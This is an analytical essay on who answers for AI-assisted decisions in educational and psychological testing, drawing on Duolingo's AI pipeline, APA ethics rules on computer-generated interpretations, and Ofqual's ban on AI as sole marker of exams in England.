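# Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions in educational and psychological testing

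## Where AI enters a test and what it means to answer for a decision

An educational or psychological test turns a person's answers into a score, which somebody then uses to make a decision about that person. Universities use language tests to select applicants, exam boards certify what pupils have learned, employers use aptitude tests to shortlist applicants, and psychologists use cognitive tests and questionnaires to help reach a diagnosis. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of the work in each of these settings. It drafts questions, monitors candidates for cheating, marks essays and drafts reports explaining what scores mean. When one of these steps goes wrong, a candidate may lose a university place or a job, and people in testing disagree about who should have to explain the loss and put it right.

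Software has marked essays in high-stakes tests for years, and the profession's rules have partly caught up. In the United States, the main rulebook is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three associations, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, those who revised the 2014 edition already saw a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them. That edition predates the language models that now write questions and draft reports.

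### One test from start to finish

The Duolingo English Test is a convenient example because its developers have described their use of AI stage by stage. Candidates take the test online, mostly to show universities that their English is good enough to study in. The description comes from Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality*, and covers the test as it ran in 2024. All but one of them work for Duolingo, so this is the company's own account.

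Assessment specialists begin a new question by defining the skill they want to measure, such as academic reading, and the kinds of text and question that would measure it. They then work with machine-learning specialists to write prompts for a large language model, a system that generates text from patterns in a vast quantity of earlier writing. In 2024 the model was OpenAI's GPT-4. The prompts can include sample passages, and the model generates new passages, questions and answers from them. Automatic filters discard some of the output, such as answers of extreme length. Human reviewers read the rest for accuracy, fairness and quality, and check for hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce. The company also runs statistical checks for questions that are harder for one group of candidates than for another group of equal ability, and sends suspect questions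 back to the reviewers. At this stage, the decision that affects the candidate is what to ask. A candidate who gets a flawed question loses marks and will probably never learn why. The test developer, meaning the body that designs the test and its scoring, and the vendor of the language model both contributed to the question.

The next step is to check the candidate's identity and conduct. In *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, Matthew Johnson (2025) sets out principles for ETS, a large American testing organisation, and gives the example of a remote test in which software recognises the candidate's voice and monitors for unusual behaviour. He warns that invasive monitoring can cause stress and raise privacy concerns. Duolingo's software compares each piece of writing with internet content and with answers from past sessions. If it finds a match, a proctor (invigilator) reviews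 the source after the session, with the overlapping text highlighted, and has to tell deceitful copying from harmless overlap. That judgement determines whether the result stands. Many developers buy their remote proctoring from an outside firm, so another party is involved.

Then the software marks the essay. Developers build the scoring model from a large sample of essays that human raters have marked from 1 to 6, matching the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference, a widely used scale of language ability. The model uses measurable features such as the rate of grammatical errors, sentence complexity and the essay's similarity to its prompt. Developers check how closely its marks agree with the raters' marks, and whether it favours one gender or first language when the quality of the writing is equal. Weekly reports show whether scores are shifting. In England, an awarding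 organisation, a body that sets, marks and certifies regulated qualifications, is responsible for this stage, and the regulator does not accept AI as the sole marker.

A mark alone reveals little about a person, so testing specialists build a validity argument, a reasoned case that the score supports the meaning people give it. Burstein and colleagues list the links in the standard version. The tasks must represent the English that students need. The score must reflect language ability, be similar on another occasion, have no other important causes, agree with other evidence of ability and suit its purpose. Automation can break a link without anyone noticing. For example, if a scoring model rewarded length, a high mark would partly measure typing speed. The developer supplies the evidence for the argument, but the test user, the person or body that chooses the test or acts on the result,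 has to judge whether it fits the case at hand.

Finally, someone acts on the test result. A university's admissions office, not Duolingo, decides whom to admit. This is the decision candidates feel most, and it is the furthest from the people who built the software. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability* guidance on AI in education also covers recommendations about a child's path through school. It calls for teachers and parents to be able to understand the reasoning behind these recommendations and override them.

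Clinical and employment tests pass through the same stages as other tests, but different people are in charge. A psychologist who gives a memory test has usually bought it from a publisher, and she may enter the answers into the publisher's scoring software and receive a draft interpretation. But she signs the diagnosis, and a licensing board can stop her practising. In hiring, an employer may buy the whole package from a vendor, and a recruiter may see only a ranked list. The tension over proprietary algorithms is especially awkward here because the employer acts on a ranking it may have no way to examine.

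### What accountability is

Mark Bovens remarks that nobody can be against accountability, and so people use the word for almost anything good. Under the narrower definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever can call for the account, such as a court, an inspector or a professional tribunal. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition applies easily to testing, where an exam board might answer to its regulator or a psychologist to her licensing board.

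For him, the possibility of consequences separates being called to account from volunteering information, even if none follow. The consequence may be a fine, a disciplinary measure or only bad publicity, and it may come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot enforce a finding.

By this measure, much of what organisations call accountability is transparency. Duolingo has a standard named "Accountability and Transparency", which it meets by documenting its use of AI and publishing research in blog posts, white papers and journals. These publications are useful evidence, but their readers cannot compel the company to answer. One of its internal procedures comes closer to accountability. Staff who want to introduce a new scoring model must write up the evidence for its validity, reliability and fairness, and senior researchers must approve the model before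 launch. Bovens would class most of this as control in advance, which he distinguishes from accounting for a decision afterwards. A candidate who disputes a score still needs a body that can hear the complaint and change the result.

Answering for a decision is also different from carrying it out. A minister answers to parliament for the work of civil servants, and a chief examiner can answer for ten thousand scripts that she never opened. A person can also cause harm without being to blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a hypothetical scientist who stumbles because of a fly in her eye and drops a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. Few people would blame her as they would if she had dropped it on purpose. But her job also gives her duties, such as checking the tubes for cracks, and she could be blamed for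 neglecting them. A faulty scoring model can cause a wrong mark just as the stumble caused the deaths, but whoever had the duty to check the model has to explain the mark.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right, often accompanies accountability, but either can exist without the other. For example, a vendor can settle a claim without explaining anything, and a regulator can ask an exam board hard questions about an error that cost nobody any money.

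With so many parties to a test, it is hard to identify who is responsible for a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, which has the practical advantage that the forum need not work out which employee did what. It can start with the person at the top and let superiors deal with their subordinates. It can pick any member and make that person answer for everyone, which Bovens thinks is hard to square with modern ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each individual on their own contribution, as medical tribunals do, which he considers the most morally adequate approach. All four approaches assume one organisation, but a firm that sells a marking engine to an exam board is outside the board's chain of command, and the board's regulator may have no authority over it.

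### Why software cannot be the one that answers

A language model can generate reasons for a mark on request, which is a little like giving an account, but it cannot be penalised for the mark. It holds no licence that a board could withdraw and owns nothing that a court could order it to pay. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes committed through AI agents, states that an AI system cannot bear responsibility in law because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity.

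The Cambridge chapter also gives a moral reason. Blame and punishment have a point only if they can affect their target, and they do not affect today's machines. The target must be able to feel, though feeling is not enough, since a dog feels pain and nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase. Some writers have suggested that a robot able to learn from praise and blame might be held responsible. Developers remain responsible for a scoring model even though retraining it after a run of bad marks resembles correction, because they decide to retrain it and bear the cost.

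This could change. Companies are not human either, yet they can legally own property and be fined. Some lawyers and policymakers have proposed "electronic personhood" for machines, and the Cambridge chapter accepts that moral practice may change if machines ever develop feelings. For now, though, a scoring model has no money or reputation to lose, as a testing company does.

### The responsibility gap

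If software cannot answer for a decision, perhaps in some cases nobody can. Matthias (2004) made this argument in *The responsibility gap*, which gave the problem its name. Ordinarily, the operator answers for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not. The operating manual in effect transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. This rule breaks down for machines that learn, because their behaviour changes in use. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this particular failure. Matthias holds that blame is fair only when a person has enough control over what happened, and concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing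 class of machine actions.

How far Matthias's argument applies to testing depends on the software. The lift in his example learns while it is in service, whereas a scoring model that changes only when staff approve a new version, as under Duolingo's procedure, applies the same rules to every candidate between updates. But its developers may still be unable to predict the mark for a particular essay, and Matthias also stresses that nobody can inspect a neural network to see what it has learned.

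The common reply is that people chose to use the machine. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2014) separates two decisions that Matthias treats as one. Engineers, funders and customers may decide to put an unpredictable system into use. Whether to excuse them for what it then does is a separate decision, which the technology does not determine. She notes that the law already holds people responsible for some outcomes beyond their control, as in strict liability. In her view, a responsibility gap could still arise, but only because people had agreed to one.

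The Cambridge chapter disputes the premise about control with the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the crash, yet most people would hold him responsible because he knew the risk and drove anyway. Automated marking is a fairly close parallel. An exam board knows that its software will misjudge some essays, though not which ones, and if it has compared the software with human markers on a sample, it knows roughly how many. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap in responsibility where nobody could have foreseen the harm. That exception shrinks as the field learns. Once some developers routinely test for bias against speakers of particular first languages, others can hardly claim that such bias was unforeseeable.

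More recent writers disagree about how much of the problem remains. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage and divides responsibility among a system's designers, deployers and operators. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) similarly holds the designer responsible for the system's performance and the physician responsible for acting on its output. By contrast, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of a large volume of activity by AI agents with no responsible entity behind them. That worry applies more to software acting independently in the economy than to a test, where some organisation's name is on the certificate.

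The reply to Matthias therefore looks sound on blame, but it does less for explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that culpability is only one of the kinds of responsibility that can be missing. A doctor may be plainly responsible for a diagnosis and still be unable to tell the patient the reasons for it, because her software is opaque. When a public agency relies on a private system, discretion moves to technical staff whose work is harder for the public to examine. A psychologist with a software-drafted report could be in the doctor's position, and an exam board that buys in a marking engine could be in the agency's. Either could suffer consequences without being able to give a proper account, and consequences are only part of what Bovens asks for.

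Duolingo's partial remedy is SHAP, a technique that splits a score into the contributions of individual features, so staff can see how much grammar or vocabulary raised or lowered it. A specialist in language testing is still needed to judge whether those features were the right ones to reward.

### How closely a person watches

Testing organisations often respond to these worries by promising a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different arrangements. Burstein and colleagues use it for reviewers who read generated questions, raters whose marks are used to build the scoring model, and proctors who look at plagiarism flags. The reviewers and proctors carry out per-decision review, in which a person examines each output before it takes effect. Duolingo's essay scoring relies on system-level oversight, in which people check samples, statistics and exceptions while individual marks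 are issued from the software's output. There may also be no human involvement. For example, an employer could install a screening tool, reject everyone below a cut-off and never look at the results.

Matthias dismissed human review of each decision in a footnote, arguing that if a human expert were available to check every machine, nobody would need the machine. This argument is weak for plagiarism, because software can search a database that no proctor could read, and the proctor then needs to look only at the matching passages. It is stronger for essays, because a careful second reading takes nearly as much work as marking by hand. A reviewer may also accept the software's output uncritically, a tendency known as automation bias.

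Statistics can reveal patterns that no reviewer of single cases would notice, such as a penalty of a fraction of a mark for speakers of one language, which shows up clearly across fifty thousand essays. But good averages don't help a candidate whose own essay the software misread.

The amount of checking does not determine who answers, either. An exam board can answer to its regulator for marks that no person looked at, and a company can have an employee approve every case while nobody outside can question the employee or the company. People who agree on all the facts about a test can therefore still disagree about who should be the actor and how closely a person must be involved in each decision. There are now four views. The first is that the psychologist or other professional who uses a result answers for it, whatever software helped to produce it. The second is that a person must make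 each judgement with serious consequences for a candidate, so software may inform a mark or a finding of cheating but never decide it. The third is that the testing organisation should answer for the whole test, and that software may handle individual cases as long as people supervise the system. The fourth is that those who build and buy the system should answer for it, because they chose it and could have tested it, while the final reviewer can rarely see its faults or correct them.

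## The psychologist who uses the result answers for it

Software can score a personality questionnaire and draft several pages about the person who filled it in. Many psychologists hold that the psychologist who uses the result is still responsible for it. She chose the test, gave it to this client and acted on the result, so she must be able to defend that result as if she had worked it out by hand. The American Psychological Association (APA) has written this view into its ethics code.

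### The rule and its revision

The APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) is the code in force, a 2002 text that the association amended in 2010 and 2016. Rule 9.09, in its chapter on assessment, *Standard 9* (2014), covers scoring and interpretation services. Psychologists who offer such a service to colleagues must accurately describe its purpose, validity and reliability, and those who use one must choose it based on evidence that it is valid. Under 9.09(c), a psychologist must answer for choosing, reading and using her "assessment instruments" properly, even if an automated service did the scoring.

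The APA is rewriting the code, and the 2017 version applies until it adopts a new text. It released a draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) and took comments until 19 March 2025, according to *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology*, a page kept by the International Association of Applied Psychology (IAAP). The draft drew thousands of comments, and IAAP expects another comment period. The programme for the APA's August 2026 convention, *Ethics Committee Presents*, lists a session on the current draft. In autumn 2026, the APA's comment page, *Welcome to APA's Portal for Comments* (2026), invited comments on bullying and child maltreatment but not on the ethics code.

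In the draft, the rule on scoring becomes 10.09(c), and psychologists retain responsibility for "scoring methods" rather than the current "assessment instruments". The change may be only a matter of drafting, but taken literally it would be more demanding for psychologists, because a psychologist knows how she used a questionnaire but may have no way of seeing how a program scored it. Another new rule makes psychologists responsible for the content of any professional work in which they use AI, including findings and recommendations. A second requires reasonable efforts to review the evidence that an AI tool is valid for its intended use. A third, on technology in general, forbids psychologists to let it override their professional judgement.

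### Computer-written reports before language models

Psychologists were arguing about machine-written interpretations long before language models existed. *The Validity of Computer-Based Test Interpretations of the MMPI*, by Eyde, Kowal and Fishburne, dates the first ones to the early 1960s. Companies later sold them for many tests used in clinics, schools and workplaces, especially the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire. Clinicians already had "cookbooks" for the MMPI, which matched common patterns of scores to descriptions of the people who tend to produce them. A program could look up a client's pattern and print the matching description. This could save a busy clinic time, and in 1969 Raymond Fowler and two colleagues presented one such service at a conference under the title "Extending Professional Time".

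In *Guidelines for Computer Testing*, Bert Green recalls that the APA was soon getting several calls a week from members with questions or complaints about computerised testing. Computers seemed to work well for giving cognitive ability tests, he writes, but personality tests caused more concern. In 1986, to keep growth orderly in a volatile field, the APA published guidelines for developers and users on how to develop, use and evaluate computer-based tests and interpretations.

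In a 1983 editorial in *Science*, Joseph Matarazzo argued that only qualified people should use computer interpretations until research showed that their validity did not depend on the user's training. He repeated in *Computerized Clinical Psychological Test Interpretations: Unvalidated Plus All Mean and No Sigma* (1986) that clinicians should treat the reports as tools and never as a substitute for professional education. Sigma is the statistician's symbol for the spread of values around an average. The subtitle implies that a computer report describes the typical person with a given set of scores, while the client may be far from typical.

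Suppose a program prints "tends to distrust others" for everyone with a certain pattern of questionnaire answers, and the phrase fits 70 of every 100 such people. The rule is useful, but it describes the other 30 falsely. A clinician who has talked to the client may be able to tell whether the phrase fits him, while the program has only his answers.

Fowler and James Butcher replied in *American Psychologist* the same year with "All Sigma and No Meaning". There is a good case for computer reports, because a program that follows fixed rules treats the same scores the same way every time, while two clinicians may read one profile differently. Researchers can also test the program's rules on thousands of past clients, which is much harder to do with a clinician's private reasoning. Clinicians who criticize the reports as unvalidated are therefore in an awkward position, since few of them have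 had their own interpretations validated.

Neither side can assume a report is accurate because it sounds right. In 1949 Bertram Forer showed that students would readily accept a vague, general sketch as a description of themselves, so a client's agreement with a report does not confirm it. Later researchers looked for the same effect in computer-based interpretations.

Matarazzo meant his restrictions to last only until research established that computer reports could validly describe an individual without a clinician's help, which he thought might happen before long. Under 9.09(c) of the ethics code, by contrast, a psychologist would remain responsible even for a program that researchers had thoroughly validated. The rule therefore needs a reason besides accuracy. The most convincing one is that a client may need an explanation of the result from somebody who can suffer consequences for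 getting it wrong, which is what Bovens means by accountability.

### Language models and the recent guidance

By the time *Computer utilization and clinical judgment in psychological assessment reports* appeared in 2006, a computer often analysed at least part of the data in an assessment. Language models make these programs harder to check. A researcher can list and test every paragraph in a cookbook program because the stock is fixed, but a language model composes new text for each client. The same scores may produce different wording on another day, and a fluent sentence may not be based on any score. The results of even a careful validation study may not apply to the vendor's next version.

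In an APA survey reported in September 2024, 29 per cent of psychologists had used generative AI in their practice in the previous year, and 11 per cent used it more than once a month. A later APA survey of more than 1,700 psychologists found that use had almost doubled in a year, according to the Dutch news report *NIP komt met notitie over verantwoord gebruik AI* in ICT&health. These figures cover every kind of use, including routine notes, so they do not measure how many psychologists let software interpret a test. Test publishers have begun to offer such software, including PAR, which sells an AI Report Writer.

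The APA's main advice on the subject is *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025), which its Mental Health Technology Advisory Committee wrote for psychologists who assess and treat patients. It covers consent, bias, privacy, accuracy, human oversight and liability. A psychologist should explain to patients how she uses AI, look for bias in a tool before adopting it, and evaluate its output critically. She is ultimately responsible for dealing with the legal risks.

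Cooper, Ardlan and Gavazzi (2026) reach a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, a report for a work group of the APA's psychotherapy division that is not APA policy. They too point out that a model has nothing to lose, even if it has a complete record of the therapy. They also warn of automation bias and of psychologists losing their skills. The loss of skills is a serious problem for this view, because a psychologist who no longer interprets tests herself will find it harder to recognise a bad interpretation.

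Gabriel Cline, a psychologist in Missouri who also serves on the state's licensing committee, compares AI to a capable intern whose work needs review. In an article from the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB), *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, he says that one AI system repeatedly gave him incorrect test results, and that he noticed only because he had the expertise to see they were wrong. His account shows how heavily the rule relies on the person reading the output, but not how often such errors occur or how often psychologists miss them.

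### When the report contradicts the interview

Suppose a bus company asks a psychologist whether a driver is fit to return to work after a collision. The driver completes a personality questionnaire. The scoring software gives him a high score for suspicious thinking, and a language model drafts a paragraph that describes "persistent paranoid beliefs" and recommends keeping him off the road. In the interview, he is calm and reasonable. He mentions that since the collision his managers have been going through footage from his cab and questioning his colleagues about him.

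If the questionnaire asked the driver whether people were watching him, his "yes" may have been true. The score would then be calculated correctly, but the paragraph would be wrong. But the driver wants his job back, and a man with real paranoid beliefs might manage to hide them for an hour. The psychologist can't settle the matter by always trusting her own impression, because there would be no point in giving the test if she overruled the software whenever its result differed from her impression.

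The psychologist has several things to check before she signs, and each is harder to check when the system is proprietary and the vendor keeps its workings secret.

| What she must check | What she can do | What the vendor may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring | Compare his recorded answers with what he remembers choosing, and score a scale by hand if she has the key | The scoring key and the weight of each answer |
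| The comparison group | Read the manual to see whether it includes people of his age, language and background | Whose data the developer used to build the interpretation software |
| The link from score to sentence | Trace each claim in the draft to a score or an answer | The rules, prompts or training behind the sentence |
| Validity for this purpose | Look for studies of the tool in fitness-for-work assessments | Unpublished error rates and unsuccessful trials |
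| Consistency | Run the same scores twice and compare the drafts | Whether the model has changed since the last validation study |

The third check matters most in the driver's case. The psychologist finds nothing in the data to support "persistent", because he took the test once and no question asked how long he had felt this way. She asks him about the answers that raised his score and, with his agreement, asks the company to confirm the investigation. If his explanation holds up, her report can give the high score, the likely reason for it and her reasons for not using the software's paragraph. Each of these steps fits the draft ethics code, under which psychologists are to consider reasonable alternative explanations, tailor computer-based interpretations to the client and document unexpected results.

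The order in which she reads things matters too, because people tend to stay close to the first judgement they see, an effect known as anchoring. She would do well to write down her own impression before opening the draft. The psychologist John Gavazzi, in his commentary on the APA's *Deploying AI into Workplaces* (2026), expects its warnings about uncritical review to be familiar to psychologists who have ever read the software's account of a client before working out their own. The APA also warns there that checking a tool's output can take more time and effort than the tool saves. The driver's report may well be an example, since the software wrote the paragraph in seconds and the psychologist could spend an afternoon finding out that it was wrong.

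### Why the workings stay secret

Vendors have a commercial reason to hide their methods, but psychologists have also long favoured some secrecy. A test is less useful once candidates know how it works. For example, a driver who had read the scoring key could avoid every answer that counted as suspicious. The draft code therefore tells psychologists not to make the scoring and interpretation of test materials public. *FAQs*, an undated guide to releasing test data under the ethics code, lists scoring algorithms among the materials a publisher may treat as secure. In *APA Ethics Code Revision March 2025* (2025), NAN, a neuropsychologists' organisation, asked its members to press for stronger wording on test security.

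In *Written Testimony of Arthur C. Evans Jr., PhD*, submitted to the US Senate, the APA's chief executive tried to accommodate both concerns (Evans, 2023). He called for greater transparency about how developers build AI tools, with protection for copyright and intellectual property, and for researchers outside the companies to have access to anonymised data. This compromise is sensible because keeping the scoring key from candidates does not require keeping it from every qualified outsider. An independent team could test the software under a confidentiality agreement and publish its error rates. The psychologist would then know how often the program was wrong and for whom, although she still would not see how it worked.

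Without such a study, she has few ways to get a second opinion on the output. Under the draft code, she may put confidential information only into secured, closed systems, so she cannot paste the driver's answers into a public chatbot to compare results.

### How much force the rule has

The psychologists' rule is stronger than many organisations' principles about responsible AI, which no outsider can enforce. The APA can expel a member who breaks its code, and the APA's *2002 Ethics Code* (2002) explains that licensing boards and other bodies may also sanction psychologists, whether or not they belong to the association. Not knowing about a standard is no defence. The driver in the example could complain to a board about a named person, who would have to justify her conclusion and could lose her livelihood. Few candidates who dispute an automated score have comparable recourse.

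Under the 2024 draft, a breach of the code does not by itself make a psychologist legally liable. A board could therefore discipline her even if a court awarded the driver nothing.

Several of the draft's rules require "reasonable" efforts, which it defines as the prevailing professional judgement of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. If most of those psychologists came to accept software-drafted reports after a quick read, that might become the standard of care. But the rules on responsibility for scoring and for AI-generated content have no such qualification, so a psychologist could make every effort her colleagues would make and still have to answer for an error.

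Alex Siegel, ASPPB's director of professional affairs, reports that many boards fear having to write rules on AI when they don't believe they know enough, and would prefer another government body to do it. Such a board may also struggle to question a psychologist about her software. It can still ask whether she read the draft, compared it with the interview and kept a record of her reasons, and those questions would probably be enough in the driver's case. They would be less useful if the fault lay in the scoring, because even a conscientious psychologist might not have noticed it.

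### Whether she should have used it at all

Critics of the rule argue that it holds psychologists responsible for tools they cannot evaluate. Diaz-Asper, writing about language-processing software in psychology, warns that a gap in guidance leaves psychologists to teach themselves about the ethical and legal issues, which may add to the risk. Defenders answer that a psychologist who cannot evaluate a tool should not use it. The draft code supports the defenders, since it limits psychologists to technology within their competence.

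This reply is better than it may first appear, because psychologists can evaluate a tool without understanding every part of it. They have always used published tests without repeating the research behind them. They read the manual, look for independent studies and decide whether the evidence covers a client like theirs. They can evaluate scoring software the same way. If enough of them refused products without published evidence, vendors would have a reason to supply it. By this standard, the bus company's psychologist should probably not have used the drafting tool unless somebody had studied it in fitness-for-work cases. She could have kept the questionnaire and written the interpretation herself.

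Psychologists in private practice can most easily refuse to use AI. One who works for a hospital or school district may find that her employer has already bought the software and set her caseload assuming she will use it. The ethics committee of the Dutch psychologists' institute (NIP) similarly fears that efficiency will come to outweigh care, ICT&health reports. It also fears that psychologists who routinely leave tasks to AI may lose the skills they need to judge its output or take responsibility for it. The committee still concludes that psychologists are ultimately responsible, though it acknowledges that it is not always clear how an algorithm reaches its conclusion.

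According to Siegel, some American states hold mental health professionals ultimately responsible for their use of AI and hold the platforms harmless. The APA's rule does not require this arrangement. A psychologist can be accountable to her client for relying on a faulty report and still hold the vendor accountable for selling it. A law that excuses the vendor leaves the liability with the psychologist, who is less able than the vendor to fix the software.

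The rule also covers only psychologists, a small minority of the people who act on test results. Recruiters with a ranked list of applicants and admissions officers with an English test score usually have no licence to lose. An applicant they reject because of a faulty score cannot complain to a psychology board.

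## A person must make each consequential judgement

A pupil in England who sits a GCSE, the national exam that most people take at 16, never learns who marked her paper, and the examiner, unlike a psychologist, has no licence to lose. Her protection comes from rules about how the exam board arrives at her mark, including one that a person must do the marking. This is stricter than the psychologists' code, which allows software to score a test as long as a psychologist takes responsibility for the result. People who take the stricter view want a mark or a finding of cheating to take effect only when a person has made the judgement, rather than just signed off on a machine's.

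Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, is the most prominent body to hold this view. Around 240 awarding organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year under its rules.

### Ofqual's rule on marking

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to awarding organisations to confirm that its rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker of a student's work. Its conditions already defined an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", and described the work as making judgements about what a learner has attained. Gateway Qualifications relayed this to schools and colleges that month in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), explaining that software falls outside the definition and that this matters for teachers too, because they mark some of the assessments. Since the definition also covers reviewing, an awarding organisation could not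 comply by having one program check another.

The definition alone is a weak argument. Its drafters were presumably thinking of examiners and had no reason to consider language models, and Ofqual can rewrite its own conditions. Ofqual gave further reasons in an April policy paper (Ofqual, 2024). Software might be biased or inaccurate, and it might award marks in a way nobody could follow, so relying on it could be unfair to students. Ofqual had not shown that any of this would happen. Because so much was at stake, it applied a precautionary principle, under which boards must produce evidence that software marks well before they rely on it. For similar reasons, it had told boards in December 2023 that AI alone was unlikely to be acceptable as a remote invigilator.

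Each of the three worries also applies to people, though to different degrees. Human markers make mistakes and can be biased, and a program that learns from their marks can learn the bias too. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson cites psychological research and acknowledges that people cannot fully explain their own decisions either. But her paper gives good grounds for treating language models differently. A model's marks can change between runs, even on settings meant to prevent this, as can the wording of a psychological report it drafts. And when a model lists the steps behind its answer, those may not be the steps that produced it. An examiner's explanation may also be incomplete, but a colleague can compare it with the script and the mark scheme and challenge the examiner.

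Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the working paper, describes AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, told MPs that month that AI still made mistakes and was hard to challenge. But Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking in high-stakes exams, given the right conditions and safeguards. She asks for evidence about the particular qualification, its candidates and its types of question, because AI that marks one paper well may not mark another well.

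Better software could meet these objections, but not necessarily one that Bauckham (2026) raised in *Ofqual boss*, an article for the teachers' magazine Tes. He wrote that a marking system "might be technically perfect" and still fail if people did not understand how it worked or who was responsible when it went wrong. Part of the case for Ofqual's rule might therefore remain even if the software were good enough to meet the other objections.

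### The update of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy paper (Ofqual/24/7130) with a new version (Ofqual/26/7350). Ofqual said that "our regulatory approach remains the same" in its announcement, which BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reposted as *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. On that basis, the ban on using AI as the sole marker still applies.

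The emphasis did change. In its 2024 summary, Ofqual introduced the subject with the arrival of generative AI and the risks it posed to coursework. In the new one, Ofqual says that responsible use of AI can improve efficiency and productivity, support innovation and promote growth. It undertakes to enable "safe AI driven innovation and growth", keep its rules proportionate and transparent, and continue to manage risks. The business secretary has joined the education and technology secretaries in requesting the paper. The new summary no longer mentions the principles of the government's 2023 white paper on AI, to which the earlier one tied Ofqual's objectives. The five objectives are the same: fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation.

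The new paper deals separately with awarding organisations' use of AI and students' use of it. In *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, RM, a supplier that is adding AI marking to its exam software, takes the update to cover the marking, delivery and design of tests. RM says that invigilation by AI alone still appears incompatible with the rules, and notes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to permit.

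Bauckham's remarks that summer were similarly mixed. In a speech reported in FE Week (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*), he said AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy in the qualifications system. He also said it was worse at marking than enthusiasts claimed and that "we must remain in charge". Ministers have now asked Ofqual to think about growth. This has not relaxed the marking rule, but it may matter later, because a precautionary rule depends on how much its maker is willing to give up for safety.

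### Where the judgement happens

Computers have long marked multiple-choice papers in England without controversy. To continue allowing this, Ofqual's 2024 paper used the government's description of AI as adaptive and autonomous. Ofqual takes "adaptive" to mean that a tool can go beyond the purpose its designers first gave it, and "autonomous" to mean that it makes decisions without a person. By this definition, a program that can only mark from a grid of answers set by human experts is not AI.

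Williamson's account of what examiners do shows why this line is sensible. For a multiple-choice question, an expert writes the question, makes sure that only one option is right and records it in the key before the exam starts, so checking answers against the key takes no expertise. For some short-answer questions, the examiner looks for points listed in the mark scheme, and experts have settled much in advance, such as which synonyms to accept. For an essay, the mark scheme describes several levels of performance, and the examiner has to decide which description fits best and then choose an exact mark within that level. However carefully the experts prepared, a large part of the judgement has to be made when somebody reads the essay.

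So in a multiple-choice test, a person makes the judgement in advance and the machine applies it. Williamson finds it helpful to call what software does "reckoning", a kind of calculation, and to reserve "judgement" for deliberation.

The type of question does not determine how much judgement an answer needs. Williamson cites research showing that examiners can match a good, conventional answer to the mark scheme but have to think harder about a long or unexpected one. Suppose a biology paper asks why a plant wilted, and the mark scheme accepts "lack of water" and a few equivalents. One pupil writes that the roots had rotted, so the plant could not drink. An examiner would see that this pupil may have understood more than the mark scheme requires. A program with a fixed list of accepted answers would give no mark. A language model might well give one, although studies have found that replacing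 a word with its synonym can disrupt a model's performance.

In this case, Ofqual's distinction permits the fixed-list program, which is certain to miss the point, and forbids the language model, which might recognise it, at least as sole marker. The best defence of the distinction is that people can inspect a fixed list. Once an examiner notices that the key omits rotten roots, the board can add them and re-mark every script that mentions them. The board has no comparably simple way to correct a language model, and may not discover which other answers the model misjudged.

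Older essay-marking engines, which learn from human-marked essays and then stay fixed, are hard to group with either multiple-choice scanners or chatbots. Williamson classes their marks as fully interpretable by experts, but no expert wrote the weights in the formula, and nobody judges the individual essay. The engines are much closer to the scanner than to the chatbot if the concern is opacity, but no better than the chatbot if the concern is that a person should judge the work. The second concern fits Ofqual's definition of an assessor more closely.

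### What candidates were led to expect

Another of Ofqual's arguments would hold even if software marked as well as people. Students work for years towards an exam with some idea of how it will be assessed, and Ofqual counts marking by trained human examiners among students' legitimate expectations. Bauckham describes an implied social contract in which students submit to standardised tests on the promise that the results will have real value in education and employment. That value depends on what universities and employers will accept the results for.

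This expectation is partly about being able to object. Bauckham told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a mark. At present they can request a second human review, but he thought this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). A pupil who spends an hour explaining the causes of a war may also reasonably assume that someone will follow the explanation. Williamson observes that any human marker, even a bad one who takes shortcuts, is at least able to understand the sentences.

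Expectations can change, however. If a board announced at the start of a two-year course that software would mark the essays, pupils who then enrolled could hardly say that it had misled them. The argument is a reason to announce changes early and to exempt pupils who are already preparing for an exam, but not a reason to rule changes out altogether.

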